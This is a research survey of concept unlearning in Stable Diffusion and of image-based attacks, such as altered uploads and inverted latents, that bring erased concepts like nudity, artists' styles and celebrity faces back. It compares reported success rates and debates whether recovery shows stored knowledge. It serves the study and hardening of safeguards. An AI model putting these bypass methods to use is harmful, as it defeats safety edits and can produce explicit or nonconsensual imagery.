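# Robustness-aware unlearning: making concept removal in image generators withstand image-based attacks

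## Concept unlearning and the inputs an image generator accepts

Concept unlearning changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. Many papers call this concept erasure and call the resulting generator an erased model. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose code and weights anyone can download. That openness explains much of the interest in unlearning, because users could simply switch off the filter for explicit images that came with the first release. For version 2.0, the developers filtered explicit images out of the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector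 flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged them in 417 from version 2.0. Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less computation than retraining it, and the edit is part of the weights that people download.

An unlearning method aims for removal, meaning that the concept stops appearing, and utility, meaning that the model still generates everything else as well as before. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both formally. For a prompt about a removed concept, the erased model and the original should have no outputs in common. For any other prompt, the similarity of their outputs should stay above a set threshold. A generator that always returned a blank image would meet the first condition but fail the second.

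Both conditions cover only text prompts, but Stable Diffusion also accepts images, and an image can contain a concept that the prompt leaves out. How much this matters depends on where the image enters the process.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An image encoder compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The model generates on this smaller grid, which takes less compute than generating pixels directly.

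The network that does the generating, the denoiser, learns by repairing damage. Training takes the latent z of a real image and mixes it with random noise e, using a formula from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

z_t = √a · z + √(1 − a) · e

Here a is the share of the signal's variance that survives at step t. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t rises. The denoiser predicts the noise e from z_t, and training lowers the squared difference between the prediction and e.

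When a = 0.25, the image keeps half its amplitude, since √0.25 = 0.5, and the noise has a weight of √0.75, or about 0.87. The noise is roughly 1.7 times as strong as what remains of the image, but half the amplitude is enough to preserve large shapes and layout. If the image showed a nude figure, the denoiser's input now contains one, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In the thousand-step schedule that Ho and colleagues used, a falls to 0.25 at around step 370. By the last step it is about 0.00004, and the image keeps well under one percent of its amplitude.

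Ordinary generation begins at that far end, where the program draws an initial latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and a sampling rule removes some of it. These two steps repeat until a clean latent remains for the decoder.

The prompt steers denoising through a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors. These vectors enter the denoiser at its cross-attention layers, where each region of the developing image produces a query, and two matrices, W_K and W_V, turn each word vector into a key and a value. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the region takes in. The remaining layers work on the latent itself. Gandikota and colleagues illustrated the difference with two similar pictures of a car made from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word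 "car", while self-attention, in which image regions exchange information with one another, helped form the car either way.

A further device, guidance, strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt c and one with null text, meaning an empty prompt. Writing these as ê(c) and ê(∅), the sampler uses

ê(∅) + g · [ê(c) − ê(∅)]

with g greater than 1. The bracket holds whatever difference the words make, and g exaggerates it. With null text alone the bracket vanishes, and the denoiser has only the latent to go on.

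### Three routes for an image

The simplest method skips the early denoising steps. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) takes a guide image, which can be as crude as a few coloured strokes, adds a moderate amount of noise and has the model denoise the result. The noise covers the guide's unnatural details but leaves its overall structure. Adding more noise makes the output more realistic but less faithful to the guide. On a scale where 0 returns the guide itself and 1 gives an unrelated random image, Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides. One of the method's two versions mixes image and noise in the proportions of the formula above, so the case of a = 0.25 is an example of such a starting point.

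Inversion goes further back and finds an initial latent that will regenerate a given image. It relies on DDIM, the sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Each DDIM step uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level. The deterministic form of DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so for a given model and prompt the initial latent alone determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains. Inversion runs these steps in reverse, from the clean latent to the noisy one.

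The reversal is approximate because each upward step must use the noise prediction from the current latent instead of the next one. Song and colleagues reported very low reconstruction error, while *DIA* (2025) describes the error as substantial in editing real photographs. This disagreement probably matters little for unlearning, since a removed concept can return even if the image is not reconstructed exactly.

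An inverted latent has the noise level at which generation normally starts, but its particular pattern leads back to the reference image. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for erased models, paired such latents with four kinds of prompt: null text, the word "image", the word "object" and the name of the concept. The null-text case is the most informative about unlearning because the prompt contains no word for an edit to intercept.

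The third route turns images into something that behaves like a word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion so that users could generate things no existing word picks out, such as their own cat or a favourite toy. The method takes three to five pictures and searches for a single vector, called a learned embedding, to represent a new word. The vector is chosen so that the model can reconstruct the pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. The search uses the same noise-prediction error as training did, but the generator stays frozen. The user can then put the learned embedding in any prompt.

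A learned embedding is derived from images but enters the generator through the text input. The term "image-side attack" is therefore best kept for the other two routes, in which the denoiser directly receives an image or a starting state computed from one. A multi-modal attack combines different kinds of input, usually an image and a text prompt.

### Two basic recipes: ESD and UCE

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) separates methods that fine-tune the model from methods that compute new weights directly. ESD is an early and widely used example of the first type, and UCE of the second. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still compares against both.

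ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the concept's name and no images. A frozen copy of the original model makes two noise predictions for the same half-finished latent, one with the concept's prompt c and one with null text. ESD then trains the model so that its own prediction for c matches this target:

ê₀(∅) − η · [ê₀(c) − ê₀(∅)]

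The subscript marks the frozen copy, and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. Suppose that in some direction the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with null text and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the target becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After training, the name shifts the prediction by the same amount as before, but away from the style. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 small updates, on latents the model generated from the concept's prompt.

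ESD's effects depend a good deal on which weights it trains. The ESD-x variant, which changes only the cross-attention layers, removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers and erased parts of many artists' styles. This broader effect reduces utility when the target is one painter's style, but it is better suited to removing nudity, because explicit images often come from prompts that contain no explicit word. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-u for nudity.

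The loss has no term for an empty prompt. ESD-u changes layers that also run when the prompt is empty, so some of the removal may carry over, but the training objective doesn't measure whether it does. The training also doesn't include latents made from user-supplied images.

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only W_K and W_V, the matrices that connect words to image regions. For each text vector c_i to be erased they choose a replacement c_i\*, and they list further vectors c_j that should keep their meaning. With W₀ for the old matrix, the new matrix W minimises

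Σ ‖W c_i − W₀ c_i\*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

The first sum sends each erased concept to the output that its replacement used to produce. The second holds the protected concepts where they were. This is a least-squares problem, so its solution is a formula:

W = (Σ W₀ c_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span enough directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates UCE with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists. The edit takes less than a minute.

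Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing 100 artists only slightly reduced the model's performance on ordinary photo captions, but erasing 500 severely reduced it. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 31.32 for the original model to 30.08 after 100 erasures and 21.06 after 500. FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 14.49 to 15.09 and then to 72.40.

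UCE replaces an artist's name with a general word such as "art". For nudity, it substitutes null text, so the edited model treats the word as though the user had typed nothing. This works as a safeguard when generation starts from random noise, since an empty prompt seldom yields a nude. But when generation starts from a half-noised picture of a nude, an empty prompt doesn't stop the denoiser from cleaning up whatever the latent contains, using layers that UCE never changed. This weakness follows from how UCE is built, so exploiting it doesn't require an optimised attack.

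Learned embeddings test a narrower weakness. They do pass through the edited matrices, but UCE computed its edit for the vectors of particular words, and a learned vector can differ from those. The ESD paper stated in March 2023 that users could not circumvent its removal even with access to the weights. In August of that year, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used learned embeddings to recover concepts from models treated with seven erasure methods, including UCE.

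### Access, and the origin of the phrase

How an attacker can use these routes depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the erased model's weights and gradients. Liu and colleagues assume this access for their attack, RECALL, arguing that many applications run openly available variants of Stable Diffusion. A black-box attacker can only query the model. In *REFORGE*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who submits an image and a prompt through the normal interface, sees the output, and does any preparatory calculation on a public model.

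Weng and colleagues use "black-box" in a slightly different sense. Their attacker fits the embedding, or inverts the image, on the unmodified Stable Diffusion and then transfers the result to the erased model. The attacker cannot see the erased model's weights but must still be able to give it a word vector or an initial latent, which an ordinary upload form does not allow. A black-box result for inverted latents is therefore weaker evidence about a commercial website than one obtained with an uploaded picture.

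The phrase "robustness-aware unlearning" comes from the REFORGE paper of March 2026. Zou and colleagues used altered images to bring back removed concepts, and they conclude that the field needs robustness-aware unlearning against multi-modal attacks. They propose no defence. RECALL, which was first posted in July 2025 and shares an author, Renyang Liu, with REFORGE, plans to investigate "defense-aware and certifiable unlearning strategies" as future work. Certifiable unlearning would have to come with a guarantee, while a method can be robustness-aware if it was simply designed with deliberate attack in mind.

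"Robustness-aware unlearning" names an aim that quite different methods can share. Some of these methods are older than the phrase. By 2024, researchers were already using adversarial training, which repeatedly trains a model on the strongest inputs found against it, to harden models with erased concepts against hostile prompts. The call for robustness-aware unlearning also hasn't settled how researchers test for robustness. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), an unlearning method from October, acknowledges that image-guided inputs can recover erased concepts, but measures its robustness on three sets of text prompts.

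## Tests in which the attacker supplies an image

In 2025 and 2026, three groups tested erased models by giving the attacker an image as well as, or instead of, a prompt. All three worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and relied on automatic detectors to determine whether the removed concept had come back. The tests differed in how much of the model the attacker could see and what inputs the attacker could supply.

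### An altered image, with full access to the model

RECALL is a white-box attack in which the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged, including the concept's name, and alters only the accompanying image. Liu and colleagues applied ten unlearning methods to four concepts, giving forty erased models. They used 142 prompts for nudity and 50 each for Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, with one reference picture per concept. The attack success rate, averaged over the ten methods, ranged from 73.4% for churches to 97.4% for Van Gogh's style.

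Some of the erased models produced the concept without any attack, so these averages need a baseline. The table compares the average success rates (%) of RECALL, the simpler inputs that Liu and colleagues also tried, and UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that optimises the prompt.

| Concept | Prompt alone | Unaltered image alone | Prompt and unaltered image | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
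| Nudity | 24.3 | 9.0 | 27.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Church | 26.4 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 | 73.4 |
| Parachute | 19.0 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 97.0 |

An ordinary picture of a parachute, uploaded without a prompt, was enough to bring the concept back in 83.2% of attempts. Adding the prompt lowered the rate for seven of the ten methods, presumably because the word "parachute" triggered the edit, which the picture alone had avoided. The rate fell from 88% to 32% for Receler, which trains small added modules against hostile prompts, but rose from 20% to 94% for ESD.

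For nudity, by contrast, the unaltered picture added only about three percentage points to what the prompt achieved alone, so nearly all of the picture's effect came from the alteration. With the unaltered picture alone, UCE's model produced nudity in only 12.0% of attempts, which is a little surprising because a picture without a prompt should bypass UCE's edit. The noise added to the upload probably explains this. A parachute is one large shape against the sky and survives heavy noise, while the nudity detector responds to particular exposed body parts. Combining the prompt with a picture of pure random noise did not help the attacker. It produced nudity in 10.5% of attempts, less than the prompt alone.

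The Van Gogh result provides little evidence about the effect of images in particular, since optimised prompts did just as well. The test was also lenient, because it counted a success whenever Van Gogh appeared among the classifier's top ten predictions.

The image made the largest difference against AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training to resist hostile prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn's model in 8.5% of attempts, while RECALL did so in 60.6%. The rates were 4% and 62% respectively for churches, and 14% and 94% for parachutes.

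RECALL checks for the concept as it proceeds and stops at the first success, while the simple controls appear to get one output per prompt, so some of the gap in the table may come from extra tries. The choice of reference picture mattered less. With four different pictures, RECALL's success against ESD ranged from 71.8% to 86.6% for nudity and from 92% to 96% for churches. But Liu and colleagues varied the picture only for RECALL, so the 83.2% for an unaltered parachute picture comes from a single image.

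The choice of prompts affected the success rate much more. The 60.6% for AdvUnlearn on nudity comes from a standard set of inappropriate prompts. Against the same erased model, RECALL reached 82.8% with prompts that other researchers had already optimised to get past a safety filter, and 32.0% with harmless-looking prompts that sometimes produce harmful images.

### An altered image through the normal interface

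REFORGE works with black-box access and again leaves the prompt unchanged. Preparing a picture took about 35 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Zou and colleagues allowed ten queries to the erased model per attempt. They tested six methods, using 150 pairs of prompt and reference picture for nudity, 45 for parachutes and 48 for Van Gogh's style. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent for the plain prompt, then for REFORGE.

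| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.00 / 65.33 | 15.55 / 93.33 | 58.33 / 64.58 |
| UCE | 54.66 / 69.33 | 6.66 / 71.11 | 100.00 / 97.91 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.66 / 62.66 | 4.44 / 57.77 | 14.58 / 20.83 |
| DoCo | 76.00 / 89.33 | 46.66 / 91.11 | 70.83 / 83.33 |
| MACE | 24.00 / 14.66 | 6.66 / 11.11 | 83.33 / 83.33 |
| ConceptPrune | 94.66 / 98.00 | 95.55 / 97.77 | 100.00 / 100.00 |
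| Average | 47.66 / 66.55 | 29.25 / 70.36 | 71.17 / 74.99 |

The averages overstate the attack's strength because some of these models still produced the concept without it. ConceptPrune, which removes neurons from the denoiser, still produced nudity for 94.66% of plain prompts, so REFORGE's 98% against it is very weak evidence that the attack works. The parachute results are better evidence because four of the six methods had brought the plain-prompt rate below 16%. For three of those four (ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn), adding the attack image raised the rate to between 57.77% and 93.33%.

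In the tests on nudity, REFORGE's average success rate was eight points higher than that of the best text attack, Ring-A-Bell, which reached 58.55%. That lead comes entirely from the results against AdvUnlearn. Over the other five unlearning methods, Ring-A-Bell averages 69.7% and REFORGE 67.3%. REFORGE's pictures did match their prompts better, but an attacker who only wants nudity, and who faces a model without adversarial training, gains little from supplying an image.

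Against AdvUnlearn, the three text attacks recovered nudity in at most 2.33% of attempts, less than plain prompts did, while REFORGE, which supplies an image, recovered it in 62.66%, or 94 of the 150 pairs. The limit of ten queries probably handicapped SneakyPrompt, one of the text attacks, since it searches by trying prompts on the model. But the limit can't be the main reason the text attacks did poorly, because UnlearnDiffAtk had full access to the weights in the RECALL tests and still reached only 8.5%. AdvUnlearn's resistance to text attacks looks real, but it carried over poorly to image inputs, which its training had not included.

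Zou and colleagues did not run a control with an unaltered picture, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from altering the picture and how much from supplying one. The alteration probably matters for nudity, since the unaltered picture achieved little in the RECALL tests. It may not matter much for parachutes, because a prompt with an unaltered picture succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 52% of attempts in the RECALL tests, close to REFORGE's 57.77%.

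### The MACE exception

REFORGE succeeded against MACE in 14.66% of attempts for nudity and 11.11% for parachutes, but in more than half of attempts against every other method in the table. MACE combines a closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights with small trained add-ons, and was designed to remove many concepts at once. For nudity, the altered image succeeded less often than the plain prompt, which succeeded in 24.00% of cases. For parachutes, the altered image succeeded in five of 45 attempts and the plain prompt in three.

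Van Gogh's style, by contrast, appeared in 83.33% of cases with the plain prompt alone, and REFORGE produced it at the same rate. MACE had largely failed to remove the style, so the attack had little to restore. The result cannot show how well MACE's removal of a style would withstand an image-based attack.

RECALL's results count against the conclusion that MACE removes nudity and objects more deeply than its rivals do. With white-box access, Liu and colleagues recovered nudity from MACE's model in 71.8% of attempts and parachutes in all of them. Access to the gradients could explain the difference for nudity but not for parachutes, because the unaltered picture alone brought the parachute back in 92% of attempts. Anyone able to upload an image could have used that picture.

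The pictures may be the reason, because REFORGE starts from a coarse version of the reference that keeps the layout and main colours but loses the detail. The other five models could rebuild a parachute from that, but MACE's apparently could not. The two groups may also have used different MACE weights or added different amounts of noise. Zou and colleagues offer no explanation. On this evidence, restoring the concept takes more information from the picture with MACE than with the other methods, which is a real but limited advantage.

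MACE may also make the model worse at drawing people. With REFORGE's nudity inputs, the images from MACE's model matched their prompts less closely than those from any other method, with a CLIP score of 17.95 against 22.33 for AdvUnlearn and more than 24 for the rest. But because the prompts describe nudity, successful removal should also lower the score somewhat, and these tests can't separate the two effects.

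### Starting states computed from an image

RECALL and REFORGE both pair the attacker's image with a prompt that names the concept. M-ErasureBench also tests images with an empty prompt. Weng and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 150 prompts per class, so each average covers about 1,500 images. An object detector found the object in 96.1% of the unmodified model's images, so a rate near 96% means that the erased concept was almost completely restored.

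The benchmark has five scenarios. One uses text prompts, and the other four use learned embeddings or inverted latents, each with white-box and black-box access. In the white-box versions, the attacker fits the embedding or inverts the image on the erased model itself. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the removed object.

| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
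|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Black-box | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Learned embedding | Black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding | White-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent, null text | Black-box | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, null text | White-box | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The results for inverted latents are clearest for UCE. They are almost the same whether the attacker has the erased model (94.9%) or only the public one (95.2%), and both figures are near the maximum. This confirms the weakness in UCE's design, which is that its model behaves almost exactly like the original when the prompt is empty.

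ESD and Receler did better in the black-box case, at 57.3% and 79.0%, so some of their removal seems to reach the part of the model that runs without words. But this protection is fragile. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with latents computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version they had edited, the rate rose to 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler. Weng and colleagues suggest that latents from a different version fall outside the region where the edited model learned to suppress the object. They also describe the rates as consistently higher than before, but UCE's fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

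Adding even one harmless word to the prompt weakened the attack. For UCE in the black-box setting, the rate dropped from 95.2% with null text to 58.9% with the word "image", 36.9% with "object" and 34.7% with the object's own name. UCE had not erased the word "image", so its edit can hardly be the main cause of the first drop. A likelier cause is guidance, which pushes generation off the path found by the inversion once the prompt contains a word. The null-text test is therefore strong partly because it reproduces the reference picture more exactly.

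Some concepts seem to need a more exact reproduction than others. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary inversion with null text kept the general look of a painting but lost the artist's style. They recovered the style only after correcting the inversion's errors, using white-box access to the erased model. An airplane is still recognisable when its details are slightly wrong, which may be why Weng and colleagues needed no such correction. In the follow-up, *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the test to twelve erasure methods and warn that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialised model reproduce the target.

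Stable Diffusion generated the reference pictures in M-ErasureBench. It may regenerate its own pictures more easily than photographs, so the rates for inverted latents may be somewhat too high for an attacker who starts from a photograph. The benchmark contains no nudity or artists' styles. Weng and colleagues also propose a safeguard, IRECE, which disturbs the suspicious parts of the latent during generation.

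### Which access matters, and what partly holds

Keeping the weights secret helps much more against learned embeddings than against inverted latents. When the attacker lacks access to the erased model, the success rate of learned embeddings falls from 91.1% to 41.2% against ESD and from 90.4% to 35.7% against UCE. Even this gain is uncertain, because Weng and colleagues raised the rates back to 74.0% and 54.2% by slightly perturbing the reference images before fitting the embeddings. For inverted latents, secrecy gives UCE no added protection and lowers the success rate against Receler by about 15 points.

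Inverted latents with null text were the most effective input in these tests, at least for objects. But an ordinary upload form doesn't accept them, so REFORGE is the more relevant result for a commercial website. Its success rates on parachutes are already serious, at roughly 58% to 98% against five of six methods with at most ten queries.

The methods that resisted image attacks did so only on particular tasks and against particular attacks. Receler did best against black-box embeddings, at 12.4%. Among concepts that plain prompts had not already restored, RECALL's lowest success rate was also against Receler, at 20% for churches. But RECALL succeeded against Receler in 78.9% of attempts on nudity and 94% on parachutes. AdvUnlearn held fairly well against REFORGE on Van Gogh's style, where the image raised the rate only from 14.58% to 20.83%, or from seven to ten of the 48 pairs. RECALL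 reached 92% against AdvUnlearn on the same style, though with white-box access and the more lenient ten-guess test. Receler and AdvUnlearn both use adversarial training on text, which seems to give some protection beyond text, but neither method kept an image from restoring parachutes.

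## Whether recovery from an image proves the concept is still stored

Most of the newer defences are based on the argument that unlearning cuts the link from words to images but leaves the denoiser's visual knowledge in place. On this view, a defence has to change the visual knowledge itself, because an image input reaches it without passing through words. VisualErase, for example, changes the visual side of the generator. Xiang and colleagues make the same argument in the TINA paper and conclude that current methods "merely obscure concepts".

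Some methods leave the model's visual knowledge in place by design. UCE edits only the matrices that connect words to image regions, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, so its denoiser is unchanged. It is less certain that the knowledge remains after methods that change the denoiser more widely, such as Scissorhands, which alters the weights a concept depends on most, and ESD-u. Researchers usually test for it by reconstruction. They take a picture of the concept, search for a latent from which the erased model regenerates the picture, and check whether the concept appears.

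### What a good reconstruction measures

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine unlearning methods on up to six concepts each. They define an image as forgotten if the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood, and a concept as forgotten if this holds for every image of it. They inverted images of each concept on the erased model, using the images' captions as prompts, and then regenerated the images from the resulting latents.

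They scored the results by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error. At 27 decibels (dB) the typical error is about 4% of the full brightness range, and at 34 dB it is about 2%. The average scores ranged from 27.3 dB for Van Gogh's style to 34.3 dB for nudity, so every erased model returned a close copy.

In the reconstruction test, the unmodified Stable Diffusion scored within 0.4 dB of every erased model on every concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts persist. But the score may not measure memory at all, since it hardly changes whatever the unlearning did. EraseDiff's nudity model, for example, scored 34.13 dB on nudity, against 34.21 for the original. Yet *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that EraseDiff's model kept generating a clothed person and that its FID on ordinary captions was 233, against 17 for the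 original. If both studies used the same weights, a model that had lost most of its ability to generate could still reconstruct a nude almost perfectly.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also measured how ordinary the recovered latents were. Generation normally starts from k = 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 independent random numbers, so the negative log-likelihood of a latent z is

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½ ‖z‖²

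Random noise has a score of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. Each model's ratio is the distance between the scores of the concept's latents and those of random noise, divided by the same distance for everyday photographs. Successful unlearning should give a high ratio. The highest was just under 2.5, for ESD on parachutes, but the unmodified model already had a ratio of 2.17.

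This check is weak because the formula depends only on ‖z‖, the length of the latent. A latent could contain a faint picture and still have an ordinary length. The ratio can also hide damage to the model. For nudity, the latents from EraseDiff's and Scissorhands' models were five to seven times as far from random noise as the original model's. The latents of everyday photographs had moved even further, so the ratios were only 0.54 and 0.80.

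Rusanovsky and colleagues also started the search from unrelated photographs and found at least ten well-separated latents for each of five pictures per concept, with average reconstruction scores of 23 to 30 dB. They suggest that erasing a concept fully may be intractable. The finding is a problem for any defence that tries to block particular latents. It is weaker evidence about whether the concept is still stored, because the unmodified model gave nearly the same figures.

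### The copying objection

An attacker who supplies a picture of a concept may get the same picture back. If any capable image model could return that picture, recovering it after unlearning is no evidence that the model still stores the concept.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, provide strong support for this objection, although they were not studying unlearning. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and inverted pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies into latents. The model reconstructed the pictures from these latents without further training. The latents' angles and distances looked much like those of random noise. But a simple linear classifier could tell the church latents from the dog latents with 99% accuracy, so they still carried information about the picture.

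In a simplified case, a network that always predicted zero noise could still reproduce a picture by copying it. Each inversion step would multiply the latent by a number slightly below 1, and each generation step would divide it by the same number. The starting latent would be a faint copy of the picture, and generation would restore the picture perfectly even though the network stored no concepts.

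The dog model could reconstruct human faces only when sampling was deterministic. When Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the denoising steps, a reconstructed human face gradually turned into a dog. Starting from random noise, the model produced only dogs. A model can therefore reconstruct something it would never generate without an input image.

Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, and had a model that had unlearned churches invert and regenerate the scrambled picture. When they put the patches back in order, a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001, though its CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%. The reconstruction scored 15 dB, compared with 26 dB for the intact picture. The scrambled picture's latent was also less typical, at about seven standard deviations above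 the average for random noise.

They worry that it will be hard to make a model forget anything if it can generalise even to scrambled pictures. They also point out that the scrambled picture was recovered less well, which answers the crudest version of the objection, that inversion copies everything equally well. But a scrambled picture is unlike any natural photograph, so the drop may only show that the model handles natural pictures better. An intact picture of something the model had never learned would be a fairer comparison, and the dog model's results on churches suggest that such a picture would be recovered well.

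### TINA and the untrained network

TINA inverts the picture with null text, so no caption can help the reconstruction. In the follow-up, TINA+, Xiang and colleagues recovered nudity in 91.7% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 66.8% and four kinds of object in 75.0% to 89.5%, averaged over eight unlearning methods. The best text attack they tried, UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged 57.5% for nudity, 46.9% for the style and 32% to 57% for the objects.

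Xiang and colleagues also erased three celebrities with STEREO, a method that searches for hostile prompts and trains the model against them. None of the five text attacks recovered any of the faces, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%.

The TINA+ paper also includes a control for copying, in which Xiang and colleagues ran the inversions on an untrained denoiser with random weights. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which a classifier still found the target.

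| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

These figures weaken much of the original TINA paper's evidence on style. TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from eight erased models at rates between 44% and 80%. The lowest rate, against STEREO, is below the 60% that TINA reached on a network with no stored concepts.

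TINA+ prevents this kind of copying by checking the latent's energy, ‖z‖². If a is the share of the signal's variance that survives, as before, a properly noised latent should have an energy of about

a · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − a) · k

where z₀ is the clean latent. Take a clean latent with an energy of 12,000. At a = 0.25, the noised latent should have an energy of 3,000 + 12,288 = 15,288. The faint copy in the zero-noise example would have only 3,000. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar collapse on the untrained network, and TINA+ penalises latents whose energy falls far below the expected value. Its results on erased models mostly survived the stricter test. For Van Gogh's style, the rate against ESD fell from 70% to 60%, while the rate against STEREO was 46%, compared with 44% before.

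The energy check rules out one way of copying, but probably not all of them, because it again uses only the latent's length. The dog model's latents for churches were about as far apart (609.9) as its latents for dogs (607.4), which implies that their lengths were also similar. An energy check would probably not have separated the two groups.

A better control would be a trained model that lacks the concept. PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, was a candidate. Xiang and colleagues mention that it could not produce a tench, a freshwater fish, so they erased parachutes from it instead, and TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures. Trying to recover a tench from the unmodified PixArt would have shown how much inversion can get from a trained model that apparently lacks the concept.

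Xiang and colleagues also found that the latents for different concepts produced clearly separate patterns of activity inside ESD's denoiser. This shows that the denoiser responds differently to a latent containing a fish than to one containing a church, but not that it could generate either without such a latent.

### Evidence that does not depend on getting a picture back

Several controls can help to separate copying from recall, but no study has used all of them.

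| Control | Result that would suggest recall | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Picture alone, with no prompt and no alteration | The concept seldom appears | Liu and colleagues, in the RECALL tests |
| Diversity of outputs | The concept appears in new poses and settings | Polowczyk and colleagues, indirectly, by generating from new prompts |
| Reference pictures that do not match the prompt | The output shows something the references lack | Polowczyk and colleagues, for nudity |
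| A model that never learned the concept | The same method fails on it | Xiang and colleagues, with an untrained network |

In the RECALL tests, an unaltered picture alone usually brought back parachutes, so copying could explain most of the parachute results. It seldom brought back nudity, so copying is a less likely explanation for those results. The inversion studies cannot use diversity as a control because they aim to reproduce one particular picture.

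If a test supplies no image, the model cannot reproduce the concept by copying it from one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) prompted erased models with the concept's name and added extra random noise after each denoising step to explore a wider range of images. The concept appeared in 30.7% of outputs for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, compared with 1.0% to 4.4% under ordinary prompting. These rates are inflated because Lu and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the output closest to the concept.

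The Memory Self-Regeneration study tested how easily a model relearns an erased concept. Polowczyk and colleagues used a few pictures of the concept to train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, in about 15 minutes. The retrained model then generates new images of the concept from ordinary prompts. Training the adapter requires more access than an image-side attack because it changes the model.

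Quick relearning does not prove that the concept was still stored, since people also use LoRA adapters to teach generators new concepts. Polowczyk and colleagues therefore trained an adapter on nude pictures of one sex and tested it on the other. After training on men, ESD's model produced 158 detections of exposed female breasts in 100 images, up from 39 before and equal to the original model's count. UCE's count rose from 95 to 167. The training pictures contained no female anatomy, so the models must already have had that knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that a concept can survive unlearning, though it covers only nudity and two methods.

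Relearning and inversion can give very different results for the same unlearning method. The table below compares them for parachutes. The relearning score is the share of the lost performance that the adapter restored, where 0% means no recovery and 100% means a return to the original model's level. The other column gives TINA+'s success rate.

| Method | Relearning score (%) | TINA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
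| FMN | 91.67 | 94 |
| SalUn | 84.78 | 90 |
| ESD | 80.85 | 84 |
| SPM | 64.86 | 92 |
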